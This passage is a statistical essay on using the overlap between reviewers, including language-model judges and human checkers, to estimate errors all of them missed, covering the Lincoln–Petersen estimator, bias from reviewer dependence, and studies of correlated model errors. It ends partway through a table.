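# Log-Linear Multiple Systems Estimation with Dependent Reviewers

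## Estimating missed errors from the overlap between reviewers

Multiple systems estimation is a statistical method for estimating the size of a set when nobody has a complete list of its members. It uses the overlap between two or more incomplete lists to infer how many members are on none of them. Biologists use it to count animals and call it capture–recapture. Census offices, epidemiologists and human rights researchers use it to count people. The set can also consist of errors. When several reviewers check the same text, code or data, the overlap between their findings gives information about the errors that none of them found. A reviewer here means any person, model or tool that checks the material and reports errors; the statistical literature uses the terms "list", "source" or "system".

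The problem arises whenever a batch of training data or code goes through more than one check. A model judge (a language model instructed to look for faults), a crowd worker, and sometimes an expert each read the batch and flag some errors. An error that they all miss stays in the batch and doesn't appear in the review records, so nobody can count such errors directly.

Reviewers may miss many errors. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI review systems on 174 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from open-source Python projects. Each pull request had introduced one defect that developers later fixed. The best systems found about a third of these defects, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%. The strongest models tested were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, so newer ones may well do better, and the results count only the one known defect in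 each pull request. Pereira and colleagues could compute a miss rate only because they had a list of the defects beforehand. A team reviewing fresh material has no such list, but if more than one reviewer has read the material, it does have the overlap between their findings.

### Two proofreaders

Polya (1976) sets out the basic argument in *Probabilities in Proofreading*. He supposes that two proofreaders independently read the proofsheets of the same book. Each notices some of the misprints, and both notice some of the same ones. The problem is to estimate how many misprints neither noticed.

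Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* treats the second proofreader's finds as a sample of all the misprints in the book. The share of that sample that the first proofreader also caught is a reasonable guess at the share of all misprints that the first proofreader caught. Suppose the first finds 600 misprints, the second finds 500, and 400 are common to both. The first caught 400 of the second's 500, or 80%. If 600 misprints are 80% of the total, the total is 750. Together the two found 600 + 500 − 400 = 700 different misprints, so they both missed an estimated 50.

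In symbols, let N be the unknown total, n₁ and n₂ the numbers that the first and second proofreader find, and m the number that both find. Let p₁ and p₂ be their chances of noticing any given misprint. If the two work independently, the chance that both notice it is p₁ × p₂. Polya then treats the observed counts as roughly equal to their expected values:

n₁ ≈ N × p₁

n₂ ≈ N × p₂

m ≈ N × p₁ × p₂

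Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels both probabilities and leaves

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Subtracting the n₁ + n₂ − m misprints already found gives the number that both proofreaders missed:

(n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m) / m.

The estimated number of errors both proofreaders missed is the number only the first found times the number only the second found, divided by the number both found: 200 × 100 / 400 = 50. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require knowing in advance how good either proofreader is.

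The formula fails when the two reviewers have no finds in common, because m is then zero. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* records a fix that a reader, Ralph Winter, sent to the journal after Polya's note appeared. Winter used most probable numbers instead of expected ones, which puts m + 1 in the denominator of the second formula. Even when m is positive, a small overlap makes the estimate unreliable, since a few more or fewer shared finds can change it a great deal.

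Polya did not prove that the approximation is good, but *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2026) proves that, for two independent proofreaders with fixed detection rates, the chance that the estimate falls within any chosen percentage of the truth approaches 1 as the number of errors grows. The bound in the proof is very cautious. With detection rates of 60% and 50%, it guarantees an estimate within 10% of the truth in 95% of cases only once the text holds about 100,000 errors. The usual variance formula, n₁ × n₂ × (n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m) / m³, is more useful at ordinary sizes. Wolter (1983) gives it in *Coverage Error Models for Census and Survey Data*, a study for the US Census Bureau. For 1,000 errors and the same two detection rates, it implies a standard error of about 26. For the counts of 600, 500 and 400 above, it gives about 10. Both standard errors measure only chance variation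 and assume that the proofreaders are independent.

The formula predates Polya's publication of it, as several readers wrote in to point out. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661 and to Laplace, who added error bounds. Adolphe Quetelet recommended it for censuses but gave it up after a critic questioned its assumptions. The estimate is now named after Petersen, who worked on fish in the 1890s, and Lincoln, who published a paper in 1930. In 1949 C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming applied it to births and deaths. The All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health describes their technique as comparing two systems, such as an official register and a sample survey. Stephen Fienberg's 1972 paper extended the method to any number of lists with log-linear models, which can allow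 for dependence between the lists. Software engineers first used the method in testing. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) credits Eick and colleagues (1992) with first applying it to inspections, where several people check a design document for defects before anyone builds from it. Eick's team had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought they did, but this is weak evidence because they didn't know how many defects had been missed either.

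### Conditions for the estimate

Wolter's study spells out the assumptions that earlier users had mostly left implicit. Four of them matter for reviewers.

The set of errors must not change while the reviewers work. Briand and colleagues do not see this as a problem in software inspection, because all inspectors read the same document. But the set changes if the author corrects the errors the first reviewer found before the second reviewer starts. The second reviewer can no longer find those errors, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.

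Someone also has to decide correctly which of one reviewer's findings are the same errors as another's. If 40 of the 400 shared misprints go unrecognised because the proofreaders described them differently, m falls to 360 and the estimated total rises from 750 to 833. Wrong matches lower the estimate. *Two improvements of the method for population size estimation*, a paper on census work, notes that perfect matching is rare in practice and that errors in both directions bias the result. The difficulty depends on the material. Fienberg and Manrique-Vallier (2008), in *Integrated Methodology for Multiple Systems Estimation and Record Linkage*, contrast a study of search engines, whose investigators downloaded the code of each web page and so had something close to a unique identifier, with four lists of people killed in Kosovo, which had no common identifier and sometimes lacked even names.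 With three or more lists, the analyst has to compare them in pairs and then resolve the contradictions, which can be done in more than one way. Review comments on code are probably somewhere in between, because the file and line number help but two reviewers can describe one fault at two different places.

The lists must contain no false alarms. A false alarm inflates n₁ or n₂ and usually adds nothing to m. Sixty false alarms from the first proofreader alone would raise the estimate to 660 × 500 / 400 = 825. This is a practical concern for AI reviewers. In the tests by Pereira and colleagues, 22% of Gemini Code Assist's comments neither hit the known defect nor made any other valid suggestion. Removing such comments takes judgement, and experts do not always agree. When three developers labelled 60 comments from one of the review systems, pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. An estimate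 of missed errors therefore depends on the standard the team used to decide what an error is.

The last condition is independent detection, which Polya calls "an essential assumption". The second reviewer's chance of finding an error must be the same whether or not the first reviewer found it. Letting one reviewer see the other's notes violates this condition, but reviewers who never communicate can also fail to be independent, because some errors are easier to find than others. If both reviewers tend to catch the easy errors and miss the hard ones, their findings overlap more than their detection rates would predict. Wolter points out that these differences in difficulty cause an error in the estimate even when neither list influences the other. Sekar and Deming called this error correlation bias.

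Cruyff, van der Heijden and Böhning explain in *Some ideas on teaching capture-recapture techniques in epidemiology and the social sciences* that it is enough for one of the two lists to catch every member of the population with equal probability, although it is commonly believed that both must. A reviewer who finds easy and hard errors equally often could therefore be paired with one who mostly finds easy ones. The two best systems in the tests by Pereira and colleagues are not such a pair. GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium ones, and GPT-5-mini found 48.8% and 26.0%. Both are better at finding high-severity defects, so a team that used them together should expect more overlap than if they were independent.

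A team can address the first three conditions by freezing the material, checking the matches and verifying each report. Independence is harder to address. Two reviewers supply three counts (errors found by the first only, by the second only, and by both), and the formula uses all three to estimate N, p₁ and p₂, leaving none to test the assumption of independence.

### The example batch and its overlap table

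All later calculations use one invented example, called the example batch here. It contains 1,000 errors. Two model judges, A and B, and a human, C, check all of the material, match their findings correctly and raise no false alarms. For each error there is a detection pattern, the record of which reviewers found it and which did not. Counting the errors with each pattern gives the overlap table:

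| Detection pattern | Errors |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 200 |
| A and B only | 200 |
| A and C only | 80 |
| A only | 120 |
| B and C only | 40 |
| B only | 60 |
| C only | 60 |
| Nobody (missed by all) | 240 |

The reviewers see the first seven numbers, which add up to 760. They want to estimate the eighth, the number of errors they all missed. In general, with k reviewers there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of finding or missing an error, and only the pattern in which everyone misses it is unobserved.

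Tables from real studies often show much less overlap. Binette and Steorts reproduce one that covers 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery in the United Kingdom on five lists, with only 221 people on more than one list. Overlap that small suggests a large unseen population, and the Home Office's estimate from this study was 10,000 to 13,000. In the example batch, two or more reviewers found 520 of the 760 visible errors, which looks far more reassuring.

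A look at the two model judges alone shows why the reassurance may be misplaced. A found 600 errors, B found 500, and both found 400. These are the numbers from the proofreading calculation, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is again 750. That is fewer than the 760 errors the three reviewers have already found between them, and well short of the true 1,000. Judges A and B are not independent, and the odds ratio measures how far they are from it. Adding up the rows of the overlap table, with C's findings set aside, gives a table with four cells:

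| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 400 | 200 |
| A missed it | 100 | 300 |

The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it does not. Among the errors that A found, the odds that B also found them are 400 to 200, or 2. Among the errors that A missed, the odds that B found them are 100 to 300, or one third. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is 6. It stays the same if A and B trade places. Wolter calls it the cross-product ratio, because it is the product of one diagonal of the table divided by the product of the other: (400 × 300) / (200 × 100) = 6.

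An odds ratio of 1 means that two reviewers are independent. A value above 1 means positive dependence, where the reviewers tend to find and miss the same errors. Below 1, each tends to find what the other misses. In the example batch, the odds ratio is about 2.6 for A and C and about 2.4 for B and C, so all three pairs show positive dependence, which is stronger between the two models than between either model and the human. Brown, Beh and Hudson state in *Can we use the approaches of ecological inference* that a total estimated from two lists is too low when the odds ratio is above 1.

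A and B cannot calculate their own odds ratio because they know only three of the four cells. The fourth, the number of errors both missed, is what they are trying to estimate. Its true value is 300, but the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives 50, the only value that makes the odds ratio equal to 1.

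## How dependence between two reviewers biases the estimate

When two reviewers are not independent, the error in the Lincoln–Petersen estimate follows directly from their odds ratio. Write n₁₁ for the number of errors both reviewers found, n₁₀ for those only the first found, n₀₁ for those only the second found, and n₀₀ for those neither found. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, write the odds ratio (OR) with the unseen count as one of its factors:

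OR = (n₁₁ × n₀₀) / (n₁₀ × n₀₁)

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the number missed is n₁₀ × n₀₁ / n₁₁. Rearranging the odds ratio gives

n₁₀ × n₀₁ / n₁₁ = n₀₀ / OR.

The estimated number missed by both reviewers equals the true number divided by the odds ratio. This follows algebraically for the counts in any batch. In a large batch, chance matters little, so the odds ratio of the counts is close to the two reviewers' long-run odds ratio, and the rule gives the bias to expect from them.

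Judges A and B have an odds ratio of 6, and there are 300 errors that neither found, so the estimate of the number missed is 300 / 6 = 50 and the estimated total is 750 instead of 1,000. The human reviewer, C, exposes the mistake by finding 60 of the errors that A and B missed, more than the estimated 50. Without C, nothing would look wrong, because the two-reviewer estimate of the total can never fall below the number of errors A and B found.

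Some authors use the inverse of the odds ratio, which *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) calls ξ (xi). For two reviewers, ξ is also the estimated number missed divided by the true number missed. It is 1/6 for A and B and would be 1 if they were independent.

The next table keeps the batch at 1,000 errors and the detection rates at 60% and 50%, and changes only the odds ratio.

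| Odds ratio | Found by both | Missed by both | Estimated missed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 1/2 | 259 | 159 | 318 | 1,159 |
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 341 | 241 | 121 | 879 |
| 6 | 400 | 300 | 50 | 750 |

Positive dependence makes the reviewers duplicate more of each other's work, so they both miss more items, but the estimate of how many they both miss falls. As the odds ratio rises from 1 to 6, the true number rises from 200 to 300, while the estimate falls from 200 to 50.

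The estimated total can be nearly right even when the estimate of the remaining errors is poor. Suppose the detection rates were 90% and 80%, still with an odds ratio of 6. Both reviewers would miss about 54 errors, but the formula would give 9. The estimated total would be about 955, less than 5% too low, but a team deciding whether to release the batch wants to know how many errors remain. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) tested pairs of lists with detection rates this high, and pairs with rates of 80% and 70%, using 2,000 simulated samples per setting. When the odds ratio was above 1, the average estimate was below the true size, though at an odds ratio of 1.1 the confidence interval still contained the true size in some cases.

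### Influence and shared difficulty

*Estimation of Population Size with Heterogeneous Catchability and Behavioural Dependence* (Chatterjee and Bhuyan, 2021) describes how both causes of dependence, influence between reviewers and shared difficulty, also occur in disease registers. A patient's presence on one list can directly affect whether another list includes them, and some patients are more likely than others to appear on any list.

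Referral is a clear case of influence. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied what happens when one source sends people directly to another, and they call these people "precaptured" rather than recaptured. Errors are precaptured in the same way when a review process passes the first model's flags to a second reviewer for confirmation. The way an organisation collects its records can also create influence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis for the national hospital database are often also responsible for reporting the case to the other registers, so one doctor's decision can put a patient on two lists.

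Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, examine two official lists of killings by police in the United States. Shared difficulty probably contributes to the dependence between them. For one list, 26 of the 50 states relied solely on public media to identify deaths. A killing that attracted reporters was probably also more likely to reach the other list, even if the people compiling that list never saw the first one.

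Either cause could have produced the table for A and B. Suppose all 1,000 errors are equally hard to find and A finds 600 of them. B then reads A's notes and finds two thirds of the errors A flagged and a quarter of the rest. That gives 400 errors found by both, 200 by A alone, 100 by B alone and 300 by neither.

Suppose instead that the judges never communicate, but 500 errors are easy and 500 are hard. A finds all the easy ones and 100 of the hard ones. B finds 375 easy ones and 125 hard ones. Within each group they work independently, so both find 375 of the easy errors and 25 of the hard ones. The totals are again 400 found by both, 200 by A only, 100 by B only and 300 by neither. Chatterjee and Bhuyan warn that the two mechanisms are usually confounded in real data, and no analysis of these four counts could separate them.

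The cause still matters because the remedies differ. Hiding A's notes from B would remove A's influence but not the effect of shared difficulty. If difficulty is the cause, the team can estimate each group separately. The estimates are 500 × 375 / 375 = 500 for the easy errors and 100 × 125 / 25 = 500 for the hard ones, for the correct total of 1,000. This requires a way to sort the errors by difficulty, and the available categories may capture little of it. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which made the original estimate of police killings, divided its records into groups and estimated that 2,103 killings were missing from both lists. Lum and Ball got 1,966 from the undivided counts, so the grouping had changed the estimate little, and they still thought the official figure was probably too low.

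### Why shared difficulty lowers the estimate

If two reviewers have the same chance of finding each particular error, and that chance differs between errors, the estimate is too low in any large batch. Let λ (lambda) be the probability that a reviewer finds a given error, and write E[…] for the average over all errors. If the reviewers do not influence each other, both find a share E[λ²] of the errors and both miss a share E[(1 − λ)²]. Each finds a share E[λ(1 − λ)] alone. The odds ratio is then

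OR = E[λ²] × E[(1 − λ)²] / (E[λ(1 − λ)])².

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of an average product is never larger than the product of the two average squares. Applied to λ and 1 − λ, it shows that the denominator of this fraction never exceeds the numerator. The odds ratio is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only if every error is equally hard to find. Binette and Steorts use this argument to prove that differences in how hard errors are to find can only lower a two-list estimate.

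A second way to write the result shows how large the effect is. The average of λ² equals the square of the average λ plus the variance of λ. Under independence the overlap would be the squared average alone, so the variance is surplus overlap, and the formula treats that surplus as evidence of a smaller total. If μ is the average detection probability and σ² its variance, then in a large batch

estimated total / true total = μ² / (μ² + σ²).

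Low average detection makes this worse, because even a modest variance is then large compared with μ².

Binette and Steorts consider a case where λ follows a Beta(1, 8) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and here puts most errors near the bottom. The average detection probability is 1/9, and half of the errors have a probability below about 8%. In a batch of 900 such errors, both reviewers would find 20, each would find 80 alone, and both would miss 720. The odds ratio is (20 × 720) / (80 × 80) = 2.25. The formula gives 80 × 80 / 20 = 320 missed errors and a total of 500, which is 400 too few, a bias of −4/9, even though neither reviewer saw the other's work. The odds ratio is much lower than the 6 in the example batch, but the bias is larger because these reviewers together miss 80% of the errors.

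The Cauchy–Schwarz argument covers only reviewers with identical detection probabilities, which real reviewers rarely have. When the probabilities differ, the bias depends on their covariance across errors, which is positive if the errors that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other. A positive covariance increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The covariance is zero and the estimate is sound if one reviewer is equally likely to find every error, a condition that Cruyff and colleagues point out.

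A single weakness shared by two reviewers can make the estimate much too low, as results for two current models illustrate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested them on astrophysics papers with four types of planted error. GPT-5.5 found 22% of one type and between 67% and 80% of the others, while Claude Opus 4.7 found 21% of that type and between 55% and 79% of the others. If the four types are equally common and the models are independent within each, these rates imply an odds ratio of about 2.1. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the number of errors both models missed would then be less than half the true number. The odds ratio is rough because the detection rates have margins of up to 18 percentage points either way. Differences in difficulty within a type, which this calculation ignores, could raise it further.

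### Reviewers who divide the work

Negative dependence pushes the estimate up, and specialization is an obvious cause. A reviewer who concentrates on security and another who concentrates on numerical mistakes may both do good work but find few of the same errors. Lum and Ball cite groups that document killings in different regions, or that draw their reports from competing political parties. Sun and colleagues mention clinics that serve separate areas and exclude each other's patients. Instructions can also reduce overlap. A model told to report only what an earlier reviewer missed will produce almost none, however many errors remain.

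The top row of the earlier table shows the result for an odds ratio of 1/6. The two reviewers find 600 and 500 errors as before, but only 200 in common. They miss only 100 errors, half as many as independent reviewers would, but the formula gives an estimate of 600 missed errors. Someone relying on the estimate would conclude that the review had gone badly and might pay for another round.

Negative dependence can bias the estimate more than positive dependence can. Positive dependence lowers the estimated number missed, but not below zero. Negative dependence can raise it without limit, because the estimate divides by the overlap, which can be very small. In the table, an odds ratio of 6 makes the estimated total 250 too low, and an odds ratio of 1/6 makes it 500 too high.

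Positive dependence seems to be the more common problem, at least in human rights work, where Lum and Ball report that most of the dependence they have found between lists is positive. A team of reviewers with strictly separate duties could well be an exception. If the reviewers specialise but all tend to catch obvious errors, the dependence could be positive or negative.

### Larger batches do not help

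More material reduces chance variation but not the bias. Binette and Steorts derive their bias of −4/9 as a limit for an ever larger population, where chance variation has averaged out. The usual confidence interval reflects only chance variation, so with more material it narrows around a biased estimate.

For A and B, the standard error is about 10 and the 95% interval runs from roughly 731 to 769. If they reviewed 100,000 errors with the same detection rates and odds ratio, the estimate would be 75,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 74,810 to 75,190. The larger review would make the estimate look much more precise, but it would be 25,000 too low.

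Even weak dependence can make the interval miss the true number of errors when the batch is large. With detection rates of 60% and 50% and an odds ratio of 1.1, the estimate for 1,000 errors is about 981, with an interval from 933 to 1,029 that contains the true number. For 100,000 errors, the interval runs from about 97,650 to 98,610, well below the true number. A bias of 2% may not matter much in practice, but in the larger batch the interval's coverage is far below the stated 95%. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) also reports a significant bias in simulations where the chance of the second capture depended on the first.

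### Why two reviewers cannot detect their own dependence

A team that knew the odds ratio could correct the estimate by multiplying the estimated number of missed errors by it. But the three counts from two reviewers cannot determine the odds ratio, because they are compatible with any value of it. For A and B, the counts are fitted perfectly by 50 missed errors and an odds ratio of 1, by 300 and an odds ratio of 6, or by 5,000 and an odds ratio of 100. Sun and colleagues note that without a further assumption, the missing count could be any whole number from zero up.

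The team cannot test for dependence by putting the Lincoln–Petersen estimate into the empty cell and calculating the odds ratio, because the result is 1 whatever the three counts are. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* computes an odds ratio for two surveillance systems by first estimating the number of cases that neither recorded. Such an odds ratio depends on the assumptions behind that estimate, so it cannot be an independent check on them.

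The missing information has to come from outside the pair. Lum and Ball borrow odds ratios from other countries where more lists exist. The review of French databases recommends at least three sources, because assessing the dependence among any number of sources requires at least one additional source. It found only one study that used three.

### Chapman's correction and zero overlap

Chapman's correction, from 1951, deals with zero overlap and with the slight bias of the Lincoln–Petersen formula when the counts are small. It adds 1 to each count:

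N ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Subtracting the errors already found from the estimated total gives the same number of missed errors as Ralph Winter's fix for the proofreading problem. Chapman's formula does not correct for dependence, and for A and B it gives 749.9 instead of 750. According to the Greek hospital study, the formula can still underestimate the number of cases when two sources are positively dependent.

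Calboreanu (2026), in *Context Engineering*, applied the correction to two AI tools. The paper proposes a method for working with such tools and uses its own production as an example. Claude wrote a draft, and ChatGPT audited it and reported 12 faults, none of which Claude had noticed while writing. Three were critical: a citation that credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a claim he had not made, a headline percentage with no explanation of what it measured, and tool counts that did not add up. With n₁ = 0, n₂ = 12 and m = 0, Chapman's formula gives 1 × 13 / 1 − 1 = 12.

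This 12 is the number of faults ChatGPT found. Whenever one reviewer finds nothing, the formula returns the other reviewer's count, which implies that no errors remain, whatever the true number is. It would have returned 7 if it had used only the 7 faults found in the first pass. The estimate is also extremely unstable. If Claude had reported one fault that ChatGPT missed, the estimate would have been 2 × 13 − 1 = 25, and with three such faults it would have been 51. Calboreanu does say that the confidence interval is extremely wide when the overlap is zero, but the paper's summary of findings still lists "Capture-recapture estimate = 12, only 7 found in first pass" as strong evidence that a single audit is not enough.

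The two tools also did different jobs. Claude wrote the draft and presumably fixed any fault it noticed before ChatGPT saw the text. If so, the draft contained only faults Claude had missed, and the overlap would have been zero however careful Claude was. Later audits of revised versions found more problems, including inconsistent priority rules and overstated claims of novelty. The revisions may have introduced some of these, but an estimate of zero remaining faults gave no reason to look for any.

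Calboreanu also calculates that two independent tools that each catch 55% of faults would together catch about 80%. But the 55% is the share of AI outputs that the author accepted at the first attempt, not a detection rate. Even with true detection rates, the calculation relies on independence just as much as the Lincoln–Petersen formula does. It predicts that A and B will find 800 of the 1,000 errors between them, but they find 700.

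## Why human and model reviewers miss the same errors, and how often

A team can measure the odds ratio between two reviewers only if it knows how many errors both missed. Researchers get that number by planting errors in the material, or by using material whose errors someone has already established. Each reviewer's recall is the share of the known errors that it found, and the coverage of the pair is the share that at least one of them found. Call the recalls r₁ and r₂ and the coverage u. Both reviewers then found a share r₁ + r₂ − u, the first alone found u − r₂, the second alone found u − r₁, and neither found 1 − u. The odds ratio follows from these four shares:

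odds ratio = (r₁ + r₂ − u) × (1 − u) / ((u − r₁) × (u − r₂))

For judges A and B in the example batch, with recalls of 0.6 and 0.5 and a coverage of 0.7, this gives (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 6, as before.

The three figures have to describe the same reviews of the same errors, and studies of model reviewers seldom report them that way. The studies may instead report how often two models give the same wrong answer, how much the models' findings overlap, or how many "effective votes" a panel of models is worth. These measures all give some information about dependence, but none is an odds ratio of detection.

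### Errors that are hard for every reviewer

Shared difficulty makes reviewers positively dependent, and in the extreme case nobody can recognise the error from the material. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write solutions to 540 short Python problems twice. Dong kept the 110 solutions that passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set, and had models audit them. Auditors from three model families, with a combined 20 readings per solution, never flagged 57 of the 110. With six families and 40 readings per solution, 32 were still never flagged.

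Two model raters judged that in 44 of the 57 cases the written specification did not determine what the hidden tests required. A reviewer who has only the specification cannot know that such code is wrong, and arguably it isn't. The ratings are weak evidence, because Dong added them after seeing the results and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the experiments. The count of finds is also generous, because a flag counted as a find whatever fault it named, and the 20 readings together flagged 36% of the correct solutions too.

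Models also tend to miss omissions together. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which model reviewers caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. Chen and colleagues explain that a reviewer can question only the items it can name, so it must think of a missing item to notice the gap. If two models each find 60% of the insertions and 10% of the omissions in a batch with equal numbers of both, the odds ratio between their detections across the batch is about 3.3, even if their detections are independent within each type.

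Some tasks are hard for both people and models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling studies with models. In the seven studies where the human labellers agreed best, their average reliability was 0.61 (1 is perfect agreement), and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. In the other seven, the humans scored only 0.28 with each other, and the models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with the humans. These figures compare agreement across whole tasks, so they don't show that people and models miss the same individual errors.

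Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much of the dependence among models comes from difficulty that people also notice. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the ordinary correlation between these records (the phi coefficient) for every pair of models. It averaged 0.391. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items on which the humans disagreed to a similar degree, and the average fell to 0.060.

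How hard people find the items therefore explains only a small part of the correlation in this test. The grouping was coarse, and finer groups would probably explain somewhat more. In Kohli's related calculation of the panel's accuracy, using ten groups instead of three raised the share that difficulty explained from 6.8% to 13.5%. Most of the dependence remained, which suggests that the models tend to get certain items wrong that people don't find hard.

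### Shared training data and model family

Models trained on similar data can learn the same false claim or lack the same piece of knowledge, and either makes their misses positively dependent. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in five functions, each breaking an industry-specific rule, and had four review tools read every function five times. In one function, none of the 20 reviews caught the violation of a medical coding rule. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, but Claude, Codex and Amazon Q never did, and Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule. Zietsman chose obscure rules on purpose, so the test illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how common it is.

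The largest measurement of shared mistakes comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another, Helm. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, on average across pairs, and 60% on Helm. Random choice among the wrong options would give about 13% on the first leaderboard and 33% on Helm.

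Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared origins. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have announced no connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those.

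These figures do not give the odds ratio, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. If two models' errors were statistically independent but the models always chose the same wrong option when both failed, their agreement on those questions would be 100% and their odds ratio 1. Shared wrong answers still matter for review. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. If a model writes a text containing an error that both reviewers would also have made, the error passes both reviews.

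Kohli's phi coefficient comes closer, because it reflects how often both models fail. Judges A and B have a phi of 0.41, so they are about as dependent as an average pair in Kohli's panel, which has a phi of 0.391. At the panel's average error rate of 32%, that average phi corresponds to an odds ratio of about 5.8. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a phi of 0.603, which corresponds to about 19. These odds ratios describe wrong labels across all items, so they are only a rough guide to dependence in a search for faults in mostly sound material.

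From the average phi, Kohli calculates the number of effective votes with a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi)

Here k is the number of judges. For nine judges and a phi of 0.391, the result is 2.18, meaning that the average of the nine is about as noisy as the average of two uncorrelated judges. This figure applies to a vote, whereas a search for errors needs only one reviewer to find the error. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Two independent judges with an error rate of 32% would both be wrong on about 105, so treating the nine models as two independent judges would overestimate their joint failures by about a factor of two.

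It is unclear how much it helps to choose models from different families. In Kohli's panel, phi averaged about 0.44 for same-family pairs and 0.39 for cross-family pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all cross-family. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, found a larger gap, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In Kohli's tests, rewording the instructions or raising the randomness of the output made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the average phi to 0.456.

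### Repeated runs of one model

Two runs of the same model differ only in the randomness of their output, so their dependence is positive and usually strong. In Zietsman's test, the five runs either all caught the bug or all missed it in 19 of the 20 combinations of tool and function. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlation between repeated judgments of the same item in every setting it examined, with seven open-weight models and 250 items.

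Dong's main auditor caught 10.7% of the defective solutions with one reading and 30.0% with eight. Eight independent readings at 10.7% each would have caught about 60%. A Claude auditor ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic. Its verdict changed between readings on only 3 of the 110 solutions, so rereading at that setting mostly repeats the first review.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared adding a second run of the same model with adding a run of a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of material (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors. Claude and three outside models reviewed the pieces under ten conditions, in 900 sessions. In the first run, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%),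 while two Claude sessions together found 64 (42.7%).

The formula gives an odds ratio of 3.7 for the first result. For the two Claude sessions that covered 42.7%, the published counts imply an odds ratio between about 6 and 12, depending on which later run is paired with the first. Claude's second and third runs found only 37 and 29 errors, or 45 distinct errors together, which gives an odds ratio of about 17. A second model was less dependent on the first reviewer than a repeat run of the same model, but still far from independent. Two independent models with these recalls would have covered about 96 errors.

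Adding a third model helped very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 2 of the 65 errors (about 3%) that Claude and GPT-5.4 had both missed, although its average recall under the same instructions was 29%. Those errors were evidently much harder than the rest for Gemini too.

Song's comparison does not show that the difference between the models caused the gain in coverage, because GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces without a failed session, two GPT-5.4 reviews covered 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair covered 82, a gap that chance could explain. Both headline figures also come from the top of their range, and other combinations of runs covered as little as 44.7% for mixed pairs and 30.0% for Claude alone.

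The paper is a single author's preprint, and the data have known faults. Song audited the records and excluded 14 failed sessions, as well as one Claude run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. No raw output survives for the remaining Claude sessions. A program matched findings to planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. All the material was in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, which made keyword matches less likely. If the program failed to recognise a particular error no matter who reported it, that error would count as missed by everyone, which would raise the odds ratios.

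### Overlap between findings

Song and several other researchers report the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of errors both reviewers found divided by the number that at least one of them found. It leaves out the errors that neither found, so it can't reveal how dependent the reviewers are. Four pairs for which the full counts are available make this plain:

| Pair of reviewers | Known errors | Found by each | Found by both | Jaccard overlap | Odds ratio | Missed by both: estimate | Missed by both: true |
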